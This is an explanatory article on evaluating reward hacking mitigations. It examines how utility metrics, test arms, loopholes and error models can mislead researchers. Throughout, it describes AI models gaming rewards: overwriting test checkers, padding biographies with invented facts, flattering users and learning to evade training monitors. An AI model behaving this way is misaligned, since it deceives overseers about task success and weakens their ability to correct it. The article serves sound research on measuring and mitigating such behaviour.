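# Gameable utility metrics in evaluations of reward hacking mitigations

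## Reward hacking, its mitigations and what a utility metric is for

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model scores well on its measured objective by exploiting a flaw in that objective instead of doing the intended task. Developers of large language models encounter it mostly during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a numerical score is used to shape the model's behaviour. A growing number of papers propose mitigations, which are changes to the training, the reward, the prompts or the model's internals intended to make hacking rarer. These papers usually claim that the mitigation makes the model hack less and leaves it as capable as before.

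The evidence for the second claim is a utility metric, which measures how well the model still does the intended task. It may be the share of programs that pass a set of tests, the word overlap between an answer and a reference text (ROUGE is the best-known such score), or the judgment of a second language model. Any of these can be misleading, sometimes for the same reason the reward was.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

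Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing an action (a response) in a given situation (a prompt). Reinforcement learning begins after developers have trained the model to predict text and fine-tuned it on examples of good responses. Developers then give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes.

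In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm, the weight a response gets in the update depends only on the scores. The algorithm takes each response's reward, subtracts the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on programming problems, with 16 responses to each problem. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that also passed every test earned 3 more. If four of the 16 responses pass and the other 12 only compile, the average is 1.25. Each passing response then gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training makes the passing responses more likely and the others less likely. A response that earned 3.5 points gets +1.73 whether it solved the problem or disabled the tests.

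For open-ended text there is no test to run, and the score usually comes from a reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the standard recipe. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(policy ‖ reference)

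where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of drifting. For code, developers can do without a reward model and use unit tests, short programs that call the code with known inputs and check what comes back. Either way the number that drives training is a proxy. What the developers want is a response that is right and useful, and they have no formula for that.

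### Reward hacking in code and in text

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few given numbers, each used exactly once, to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a programming task with two files. The model writes its expression in one file, and a function in the other checks that the expression uses the right numbers and hits the target. The model can edit both files, so it can rewrite the function to always return True or swap the target for an easier one. Training rewards any response that passes the check. The researchers also compute a true reward, which is not used in training, by testing the expression against the original problem. They count a response as a hack when it passes the check but fails the original problem.

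A small amount of cheating in the fine-tuning data was enough to set off reward hacking. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, keeping every solution that passed the check. Roughly 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked on 96% of problems, almost always by overriding the checker.

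Reward hacking is less clear-cut in text, because nobody can compute the true reward for prose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. The company had trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with a reward signal for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that it later audited, this signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them, though nobody had intended to reward those words. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. The example is mild, but *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists it among recent reward hacks in frontier models. As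 in Countdown, a flaw in the score (the loophole) rewards a feature that is easy to produce, and training makes that feature more common.

### When a proxy is hackable

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, the true one and the proxy, and write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

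J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy score but makes the true outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A proxy that rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0], is hackable. It gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, [1, 1, 0], ignores the kitchen but never ranks a worse plan above a better one. The plan with the higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms. The other plan can make up for at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so its true reward can equal but not exceed the first plan's.

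That second proxy is safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan. If the robot can act at random, the proxy fails as well. Cleaning the attic one day in ten earns 0.1 on the proxy and a true reward of 0.1, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and a true reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. A language model that samples its responses is also a randomised policy.

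The definition is strict: a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not training would ever produce them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and show that useful unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite. A small set is the relevant case for judging a utility metric, because an evaluation compares a few specific models, or arms, typically one trained with the mitigation and one trained without. A metric that is hackable in general can still rank those two arms correctly, but the evaluation goes wrong when the metric reverses their order.

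### Families of mitigation

Most published mitigations belong to one of five families.

Penalising or dropping flagged responses means running a monitor during training and either subtracting reward from the responses it flags or leaving them out of the update, as Wong and colleagues do. Repairing the reward model means retraining it on examples where a polished wrong answer loses, or editing its weights directly, as *HARVE* (2026) does. Changing the training prompts can mean forbidding the hack or, in inoculation prompting, asking for it. The test prompt then omits the request, in the hope that the model will hack only when asked. Filtering data removes examples of hacking before the model learns from them, which is part of how OpenAI dealt with the goblins. Steering activations means finding a direction in the model's internal numerical states that is associated with hacking and suppressing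 it as the model generates text, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026). Wu and Tang instead use such a direction to discount rewards during training.

All five mitigations can have unwanted side effects. A monitor can flag honest work, a filter can discard good examples along with bad ones, and a steering direction may encode other behavior besides the hack.

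### Why studies report two numbers

Studies report a utility metric beside the hack rate (the share of responses that exploit a loophole) because a low hack rate means little alone. A model can get one easily, for example by returning blank files. Khalifa and colleagues give perhaps the clearest demonstration. They tried penalties, two prohibitive prompts, inoculation prompting and data filtering on the same model, and all of them pushed the hack rate below 20%. The rate of true solutions, however, fell to zero under the stricter prohibitive prompt, settled near 40% under the milder one and reached about 78% with filtered data. Someone looking only at hack rates might have picked the stricter prompt, since prompts suppressed hacking faster than penalties did.

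The 2025 post *Steering RL Training* describes two goals for a mitigation, eliminating hacking and preserving what the model learns about coding. Wong and colleagues also want performance to keep improving during training once the hack is gone. Readers therefore need to know the set of alignment-utility tradeoffs a mitigation offers, meaning how much hacking it removes and how much performance is lost as a result. The utility metric measures the performance side of these tradeoffs.

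Khalifa and colleagues could compute true solutions because arithmetic is easy to check. Few tasks are like that. The three environments that Wong and colleagues built are more typical of what researchers have to work with:

| Environment | What training rewards | Loophole | Utility metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Passing unit tests; a little for code that compiles | Redefine the function that runs the tests | Passing all unit tests |
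| Medical chat | Agreement with a physician's reference answer; half as much for agreeing with the patient when otherwise wrong | Go along with the patient's mistaken suggestion | Agreement with the physician's reference answer |
| Biography writing | Number of facts, share of facts that are true, quality score from a language model | Add many facts at the expense of truth | Sum of the scores for detail, correctness and quality |

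Each entry in the last column is a proxy. Code can pass every test in a suite and still fail on an input that the suite lacks. A sound medical answer may differ from what one physician wrote. The biography metric needs the most scrutiny because it has the same components as the reward. A model that has learned to raise its reward by piling up facts can raise the detail component of the metric in the same way, and only the correctness and quality components can offset that gain.

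OpenAI had a similar problem with a product used by millions of people. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. The changes in training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI writes that it treats its pre-release evaluations "as a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Those evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. In trials of this kind, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and trial results instead. OpenAI does not specifically blame the overlap between reward and evaluation, but clicks seem unlikely to have exposed a fault they had helped to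 create.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies of evaluation and safety. They treat benchmark scores and reward signals as related versions of one measurement problem, in which optimisation or selection exposes the mismatch between a proxy and its target. They note that the failures need not share a single cause. Selection also matters for a utility metric, even if no model ever trains on it, because researchers use the metric to tune their mitigation and choose which version to publish.

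### Exploited and confounded metrics

A utility metric can mislead because it is exploited or because it is confounded, and the two problems need different remedies. A metric is exploited when its score rises because the model has learned to satisfy it without doing the task. It is confounded when its score changes because of something other than task ability, such as response length or format, that happened to change with the mitigation.

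Answer length can lead to a utility metric being either gamed or confounded. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, as Wang and colleagues recount, and reward models pick up this preference, so a policy trained against such a reward model learns to pad. If the utility metric is a language-model judge that also scores longer answers higher, the padding exploits the metric. The metric is confounded, not gamed, when a mitigation shortens answers and utility is measured by word overlap with a long reference text. The score then drops because there are fewer words to match, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

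The remedy depends on whether training pushed the model towards behaviour that raises the metric without improving quality. If it did, the researcher needs a metric that the model cannot manipulate. Wu and Tang, for example, let the model edit the tests when they measure the hack rate but not when they measure coding ability. If training did not push the model that way, blocking access to the tests does not help, and the researcher has to hold length or format constant, or at least measure how much it changed.

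Confounding has no usual direction, but exploitation usually inflates the score of the unmitigated arm, where nothing has stopped the model from learning the exploit. This makes a good mitigation appear to reduce utility more than it does. But Wong and colleagues find that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it by exploiting flaws in language-model judges. If a similar judge supplies the utility metric, the mitigated arm may be the one with the inflated score.

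### An error model for the utility metric

A little algebra covers both problems. Suppose that every response is either correct or wrong, and that the metric either accepts or rejects it. Let

- s be the true success rate, the share of responses that are correct;
- a be the share of correct responses that the metric accepts;
- f be the share of wrong responses that the metric accepts.

A wrong response that the metric accepts is a false pass, and a correct one that it refuses is a false rejection. Correct responses contribute s·a to the measured rate and wrong ones contribute (1 − s)·f, so the measured rate is

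M = s·a + (1 − s)·f.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents the formula as the classical misclassification relationship. The standard way of solving it for s goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, who wanted to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In that literature, a is the sensitivity and 1 − f is the specificity. The formula also holds for graded scores such as ROUGE if a and f are the average scores of correct and wrong responses.

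For a single model, M matches the true success rate only by luck. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge with a = 0.9 and f = 0.3, which overstates the success rate of any model whose true rate is below 75% and understates it above 75%. As the true rate rises, the judge has fewer wrong answers to accept by mistake and more right answers to reject by mistake.

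Researchers often hope that such errors cancel in a comparison. Rewriting the formula as M = f + (a − f)·s shows when they do. If a and f are the same in both arms, subtracting one measured rate from the other leaves

M_mitigated − M_unmitigated = (a − f)·(s_mitigated − s_unmitigated).

As long as a exceeds f, the measured change has the right sign but is too small. With the judge from Lee and colleagues, a true loss of 10 points appears as a loss of 6. So even stable errors make a mitigation look less harmful than it is.

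If a or f differs between the arms, the measured difference can also have the wrong sign. A mitigation may change f by design, because a successful hack is a wrong response that the check accepts. Wherever the utility metric shares the training reward's loophole, removing hacks therefore removes false passes. Two worked cases show the consequences, both assuming a = 1, which means that the metric accepts every correct response.

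| Case | Arm | True success s | False-pass share f | Measured rate M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain that reads as a loss | Unmitigated | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.440 |
| | Mitigated | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.392 |
| Loss that reads as a gain | Unmitigated | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.392 |
| | Mitigated | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.405 |

In the upper case the mitigation works as hoped. The model solves 6 points more of the problems, and far fewer of its failures pass the tests. Yet the metric drops by 4.8 points, and a reader would conclude that making the model more honest reduced its ability. Any false-pass share below 0.125, not just 0.05, is enough to hide the gain.

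The lower case is more dangerous because the error favours the researcher's own claim. The mitigated model's solve rate is 6 points lower, but the metric shows a gain of 1.3 points because more of the model's wrong answers pass. Training against a monitor may have taught it to write answers that look right. The mitigated arm's false-pass share only needs to rise above about 0.13 for the metric to show no loss.

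*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) offers some evidence on how much a and f differ between real models. Fiedler had language-model judges mark the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, a − f for one judge was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell right from wrong for Gemma but did tolerably for Qwen. On mathematics, where the judge's behaviour was steadier, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point difference in the opposite direction. Correcting for the judge's errors does not help if the researcher measures them on one model and assumes they are the same for both. In biology, this produced a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was actually positive.

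The arms of a mitigation study differ in the respect that matters for f, because the purpose of the treatment is to change what the model does when it cannot find the right answer. This is true even though two arms that start from the same base model may well be more alike overall than Gemma and Qwen, which come from different companies.

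## Choosing which models to compare and under what conditions

A researcher has to decide which models to train and how to test them before choosing a utility metric, because a good metric doesn't make up for a bad comparison. For example, the metric may correctly show that the mitigated model writes better code than a model that no longer attempts to write code, but this is weak evidence that the mitigation preserved any utility.

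### The four arms

A study of a training-time mitigation can compare four versions of the same model:

- the before-training arm, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning;
- the no-loophole arm, which learns from the same tasks after the researcher has removed the flaw;
- the unmitigated arm, which trains with the loophole and with nothing to discourage its use;
- the mitigated arm, which trains with both the loophole and the mitigation.

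Wong and colleagues use all four arms in each of their three environments and repeat every training run with ten seeds. Many studies have fewer arms, which limits the conclusions they can support.

The most obvious comparison is between the mitigated and unmitigated arms. It shows whether the mitigation had any effect, but it is a poor test of preserved capability because hacking does so much damage to the unmitigated arm. Wu and Tang provide a clear case. They trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on LeetCode programming problems, and their mitigation discounted the reward of responses whose internal activations pointed in a "shortcut" direction. They also tested the models on HumanEval, a public set of short Python exercises. They ran the training with and without the loophole, and with and without the mitigation:

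| Training condition | Hack rate | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no mitigation | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Loophole, mitigation | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| No loophole, no mitigation | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| No loophole, mitigation | 2.7% | 15.0% | 67.8% |

The mitigated model solves ten times as many LeetCode problems as the unmitigated one, but the unmitigated one solves only 1.2%. It had learned to replace the tests with print statements, which earned full marks, so training did not push it to keep writing working solutions. Almost anything that interrupted the hacking would have led to a higher solve rate, quite possibly including skipping the training altogether.

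The no-loophole arm is a more demanding baseline, since it shows what the same training achieves when there is nothing to exploit. Against this arm, the mitigated model is 3.2 points short on LeetCode and 3.0 short on HumanEval. One can also express the result as the share of the damage that the mitigation undid. If U is the utility of an arm, then

share recovered = (U_mitigated − U_unmitigated) / (U_no-loophole − U_unmitigated).

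For Phi-4-mini on LeetCode, this share is 10.8 / 14.0, or 77%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the other main model in the study, the three scores are 5.1%, 1.9% and 6.8%, so the share is 65%. "Recovered most of the loss" fairly describes both results, but "preserved capability" does not, at least on LeetCode.

The before-training arm shows whether the model learned anything. Wu and Tang's results tables have no such row, so a reader cannot tell whether 12.0% is an improvement on where Phi-4-mini started. An experiment by Wong and colleagues shows why this can matter. They penalised coding responses flagged by a language model monitor, Qwen3 235B, and the trained model solved 12.7% of test problems. This was slightly above the score before training and far below the no-loophole arm, so 400 steps of reinforcement learning had taught the model almost nothing about solving the problems. Without the before-training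 score, a reader could easily take 12.7% for a modest success.

The before-training arm can also be too easy to match, because a mitigation that stopped the model from learning would keep the hack rate near zero and leave capability unchanged. Wong and colleagues therefore require that performance in a good test environment can still improve during training once the loophole is removed. The gap between the before-training and no-loophole arms measures this room for improvement. If the gap is close to zero, the study cannot show whether a mitigation preserves learning or prevents it.

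The last row of the table is a useful addition to the standard four arms because it applies the mitigation where there is no loophole. Any loss of performance there comes directly from the mitigation, not from leftover damage from hacking. The reward discount lowered Phi-4-mini's score on LeetCode by 0.2 points. A rival method, which strips the shortcut direction out of the model's activations while it generates responses for training, lowered scores by 2.6 points on LeetCode and 3.0 on HumanEval. Wu and Tang attribute differences of this size to sampling variance. They may be right, but a loss caused by the mitigation would look much the same, and only this arm gives a chance of detecting one. This arm also matters most to a developer who does not know whether a training environment has a loophole and wants to apply the mitigation everywhere as a precaution.

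Other arms can help explain where a loss comes from. Wong and colleagues train against a monitor with the correct labels, and against simulated monitors whose labels they flip at random to give 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy. Real monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy, because a model can learn to evade a monitor whose mistakes follow a pattern. Without the simulated monitors, readers could easily blame the poor utility on monitoring in general.

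It is also worth comparing a mitigation with a simple alternative, such as a prompt. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek and colleagues steer the activations of Qwen3.5-27B without retraining it. The study therefore has no equivalent of the no-loophole and unmitigated training arms, and its main baseline is the same model without steering. They also test a version with a list of anti-hacking principles in its prompt instead of steering. On coding tasks, this version hacked 2% of the time and solved 77% of ordinary problems, about as good as the steered versions. Their case for steering therefore rests on robustness, because most of the prompt's benefit disappeared when they added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to disregard any such rules.

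### Opening and closing the loophole

Researchers have to leave the loophole open when they measure the hack rate, to see whether the model will exploit it, and close it when they measure utility. If it stays open during the utility test, successful hacks count as evidence that the model can do the task.

The Countdown experiments of Khalifa and colleagues show how large the error can be. Their worst-affected model hacked 96% of problems, so it passed the editable check at least 96% of the time and truly solved at most 4%. The version that learned from cleaned data truly solved about 78% and hardly ever hacked, so it passed the check about 78% of the time. Cleaning the data therefore lowered the pass rate on the editable check by about 18 points while raising the rate of true solutions by at least 74. This is the most extreme case of the error model from the previous section, because nearly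 every wrong answer from one of the two models counts as a pass.

Wu and Tang let their models rewrite the tests only during the hack-rate measurement, so rewriting the tests cannot raise any of their pass rates.

Wong and colleagues also measure performance with the loophole disabled, though what this means depends on the task:

- In the coding environment, the performance score counts only solutions that pass the original tests.
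- In the medical environment, the performance test leaves out the leading questions in which patients suggest a diagnosis.
- In the biography environment, the loophole is a double weight on detail in the training reward. The performance score restores equal weights. This removes the extra incentive, but as the next part explains, it does not stop a padded biography from scoring well.

In the open condition, the name of the test function affects which habit the hack rate captures. The coding prompt always calls this function run_tests during training, but Wong and colleagues replace the name with one of eleven others, such as verify_answer, when they test the hack rate. The test would then miss a model that had only memorised the habit of writing a function called run_tests, but would still detect one that had learned to override whatever function checks its work.

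Even with the loophole closed, the utility score can understate a model's ability. A model that has spent hundreds of steps learning to rewrite tests may keep doing so after it stops working, and fail problems it could have solved. Phi-4-mini's results are consistent with this. The unmitigated model solved almost nothing on LeetCode, where it had learned to hack, but still solved 57.3% of HumanEval. HumanEval is easier, so the contrast is only suggestive. A hacking model's score with the loophole closed is best read as a measure of what it does by habit, and a little further training or a different prompt might recover much of its remaining ability.

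Meek and colleagues measure hacking and capability on different versions of the same tasks. They measure hacking with ImpossibleBench, which takes ordinary programming problems and changes the tests to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking. They measure capability on the original problems with the tests intact. The unsteered model hacked 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the original ones. With one of the steering vectors, which was optimised to make honest statements more likely, the model hacked none of the impossible tasks and solved 82% of the original ones.

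The original problems are a necessary control because steering can make the model give up too soon. Meek and colleagues found that one of their steering directions was partly a direction for finishing up. Steering along it made the model more inclined to reject a hack, but also more inclined to submit whatever it had. Submitting a failing solution is the right thing to do on an impossible task, but on a solvable one it means quitting early. A test using only impossible tasks would therefore have given a good score to a vector that made the model quit early. With this direction, solve rates stayed between 70% and 77% across all nine strengths and variants they tested, so early quitting does not seem to have been a serious problem.

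The paired design can count a hack as a solution, because a model that fails to solve an original problem may still pass by special-casing the tests if it can see or edit them. The unsteered model hacks more, so it would presumably get more of these false passes. This bias would work against the mitigation, so it cannot explain the score of 82%, but it could make a harmless steering vector appear to reduce performance slightly. Scoring the original problems on held-out tests would remove the bias.

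Wong and colleagues, who include an arm with the loopholes closed, conclude that no intervention fully removed hacking without some effect on performance. The medical environment comes closest to an exception. There, their best probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, cut hacking by 22.4 points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. Their best language-model monitor cut hacking by 23.2 points with no loss in performance. Both brought hacking down to the level of the no-loophole arm. These changes are measured relative to the unmitigated arm, so "no loss" means that the mitigated model performed as well as the hacking one. It doesn't show whether the mitigated model performed as well as the no-loophole arm.

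They also count failures in an unusual way. A coding run counts as hacked if hacks outnumber correct responses, or if the share of correct responses drops below half of what it was before training. Twelve of their 670 runs degenerated like this, often into trivial programs that a monitor did not flag. Counting these as failures is sensible, since a mitigation has not worked if the model prints "Hello, world!" for every problem. But their headline hacking figure therefore includes a crude utility test, so it is not directly comparable with a plain hack rate from another study.

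### Keeping the metric independent of the reward

Closing the loophole is not enough if the utility metric is built from the same scores as the reward, as in the biography task. One language model extracts up to 20 factual claims from each biography, and another checks each claim against the start of the person's Wikipedia article. The detail score is the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. The correctness score is the share of claims that the article supports. A third model scores quality. The performance metric is the sum of the three scores minus a small penalty for overly simple prose. The loophole reward is the same, except that it counts detail twice.

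| Arm | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Performance | Supported claims (approx.) | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | at most about 1.40 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Unmitigated | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| Best language-model monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

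The unmitigated model, which pads its biographies with invented dates and places, has the highest performance of the four. It scores higher than the no-loophole arm, which was trained with the performance metric as its reward. That arm's three scores add up to 1.40, and the penalty can only lower the total. Someone who judged the monitor by this metric would conclude that it lowered performance by 0.21 points, or 14% of the unmitigated model's score, even though the monitored model's claims are about three times as likely to be right.

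The last two columns are rough estimates from the averages. Multiplying detail by 15 gives the number of claims, and multiplying that by correctness gives the number that Wikipedia supports. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the article may not mention it. Compared with the model before training, the hacking model adds about nine unsupported claims for every half a supported one. Counted this way, the no-loophole arm comes first, the monitored arm second and the hacking arm third.

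Wong and colleagues publish the separate scores and warn that performance "appears high" after unmitigated training. They also use these scores to define hacking in this task, as correctness below 0.20 together with detail above 0.70. Alignment and utility are therefore both calculated from the same measurements, and an error in extracting or checking claims would affect both. A count of supported claims minus a penalty for unsupported ones would be harder to inflate by padding, though the size of the penalty would be a matter of judgement.

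The medical environment has a milder version of the problem. The same language model, with the same prompt, compares answers with the physician's reference for both the training reward and the performance score. Leaving out the leading questions removes the intended loophole but not any other weakness in the judge that a model might have found during training, such as a bias toward answers that cover every possibility. A different judge, or a sample of human verdicts, would be a better check on the trained models.

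Countdown-Code avoids these issues because its measure of success is exact, so a model cannot improve its score without solving more problems. Of the interventions that held hacking below 20%, only reward penalties and cleaned data preserved true performance. The rate of true solutions recovered and kept rising throughout training with penalties, whereas it fell early and only partly recovered with inoculation prompting.

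Khalifa and colleagues withhold the true reward from training except in the penalty arm, where they use it to identify hacks. A response that passes the check earns 1 if it is truly correct and 1 − p if it is wrong, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The penalised model therefore trains on a signal derived from the utility metric. This would be a serious objection to the result if the metric were noisy, but it is less serious here because an exact metric has no flaw for the model to exploit. The penalty arm still had better information than the prompting arms, which somewhat favours it in the comparison. Khalifa and colleagues reply that every hack in this environment requires editing a file, so comparing the files before and after would identify the same responses without knowledge of the right answer.

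A utility metric is unsafe when it shares a weakness with the reward. It can closely resemble the reward and still be safe if both are exact. If the reward has a known flaw, the metric should at least not share it.

### Differences between arms that no metric repairs

Even an exact metric measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two arms. If the mitigated arm also had more training, easier problems or more careful tuning, the measured difference will include the effects of those as well as the effect of the mitigation.

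#### Training and tuning

The simplest precaution is to give every arm the same number of training steps and settings. Wu and Tang used 200 steps and one optimiser configuration for every arm in their main comparison. Wong and colleagues tuned their settings once, on the coding environment, then froze them for all environments and interventions. Freezing the settings prevents a researcher from favouring the new method when tuning. It could also disadvantage a mitigation that needs different settings, such as a lower learning rate, so a fair alternative is to give each arm the same tuning budget.

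Models trained for the same number of steps may not learn from the same number of responses, because some mitigations drop flagged responses from the update. If a batch has 256 responses and the monitor flags half, the model learns from 128. A loss of utility may then come mostly from the smaller batch rather than from removing hacks. A control arm that drops the same number of responses at random could test this. Filtering training data raises the same issue because it shrinks the dataset. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on how much cheating in the fine-tuning data is enough to cause hacking later. They kept each dataset at 2,000 examples and replaced honest solutions with cheating ones to make up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total, so differences between the resulting models could not come from the amount of data.

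A mitigation may delay hacking without preventing it, so an evaluation at a fixed training step may come before the hacking starts. Wong and colleagues checked for this after finding that easier problems reduced hacking. They extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes.

#### Task difficulty

The difficulty of the training problems alone can change the hack rate as much as a mitigation does. Wong and colleagues built three coding datasets of equal size, on which the model scored 20%, 38% and 49% before training. Without any mitigation, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. On the easiest set, hacking also began about 70 steps later, and final performance on the same test problems was about 4 points higher. Wu and Tang similarly found that Phi-4-mini hacked almost every time after training on medium and hard problems,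 but that hacking never became established when they trained it on easy and medium ones. This is probably because cheating adds less reward when a model often earns it honestly.

A study that trains its mitigated arm on easier problems can report less hacking and better performance even if the mitigation is useless. Wong and colleagues deliberately include easier problems in their improved interventions, along with a more sensitive monitor and other changes. Comparing the full intervention with the unmitigated arm cannot show which changes were responsible for the effect, so they also remove one component at a time. Each component contributed in the medical environment, but in the biography environment, easier data slightly weakened the probe's effect.

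#### Prompts that differ between training and test

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour only during training, so the arms differ by design. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) demonstrates the method by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model picks up both habits. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answers in English but still often uses capitals. The paper's explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

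In the same experiment, asking for Spanish reduced GPT-4.1's utility by making it worse at learning the capitals, which was the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. This did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B, so the side effects of an inoculation prompt appear to vary between models.

The inoculated model's score is hard to compare with the control model's because only the inoculated model is tested with a different prompt from the one used in training. A drop in its score could mean that it learned less, or that it learned well but responds less reliably to the unfamiliar prompt. Testing it with the training prompt would not make the score more informative. When Khalifa and colleagues told the model during training that it could override the checker, it did so nearly 100% of the time, and almost never once they removed the instruction. Under the training prompt, its rate of true solutions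 would have been close to zero regardless of its ability.

Testing all arms under both prompts would help to separate these explanations, as would adding a placebo prompt. Tan and colleagues used one in an experiment on models that learn to write insecure code and then misbehave more broadly. They compared a prompt describing the flaw in the code with a very similar one that did not mention it, and only the prompt describing the flaw protected against the broader misbehaviour. In a utility comparison, a placebo arm would show how much of any loss comes from changing the prompt alone. Measuring the hack rate also requires several test prompts. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out the broader misbehaviour in inoculated models, even though the training had never used those words.

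#### Settings chosen on the test set

Trying several versions of a mitigation on the test set and reporting the best tends to produce a score that is too high. Wu and Tang appear to have done this for one model, Phi-4-mini. They chose the strength of their penalty from an experiment in which that model's hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% as the strength doubled from 1 to 2. Their main test result for the model is also 24.9%. They then used the same strength for Llama and two Qwen models, so the problem doesn't affect those results, which show the same pattern. The 12.0% solve rate for Phi-4-mini may be somewhat too high.

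Readers can make the same mistake when they pick the best row from a table. Meek and colleagues chose their layer and thresholds on separate validation tasks and report every setting they tested, which is good practice. But the 82% solve rate is the highest among 21 interventions, each tested on 30 tasks run twice. If all 21 had a true solve rate of 75% and the 60 runs were independent, the highest observed rate would be expected to be about 85%. Every intervention was tested on the same tasks, which makes the true spread smaller, but 82% is still unremarkable as a maximum. The steering vector that scored 82% scored 77% at a slightly lower strength and 72% at a slightly higher one. There is little reason to think it made the model better at programming. The fall in the hack rate is much more reliable, since nearly all the interventions produced one.

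#### Contaminated benchmarks and format learning

Several results from 2025 give reason to doubt that a rising score during training shows the model is learning the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only the required answer format raised it by 13.8. Models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained nothing from random or format-only rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out the Qwen model's existing, useful habit of reasoning by writing code.

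Two replies offer less flattering explanations. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and the model reproduced the rest more than half the time. It could not do this with problems published after its release. This suggests that the benchmark was in its training data, and that reinforcement learning with random rewards made it better at recalling answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argued that several papers of this kind understated how well the models did before training, partly because of unsuitable prompts and answer formats. If so, some of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to format answers so that the grader could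 read them.

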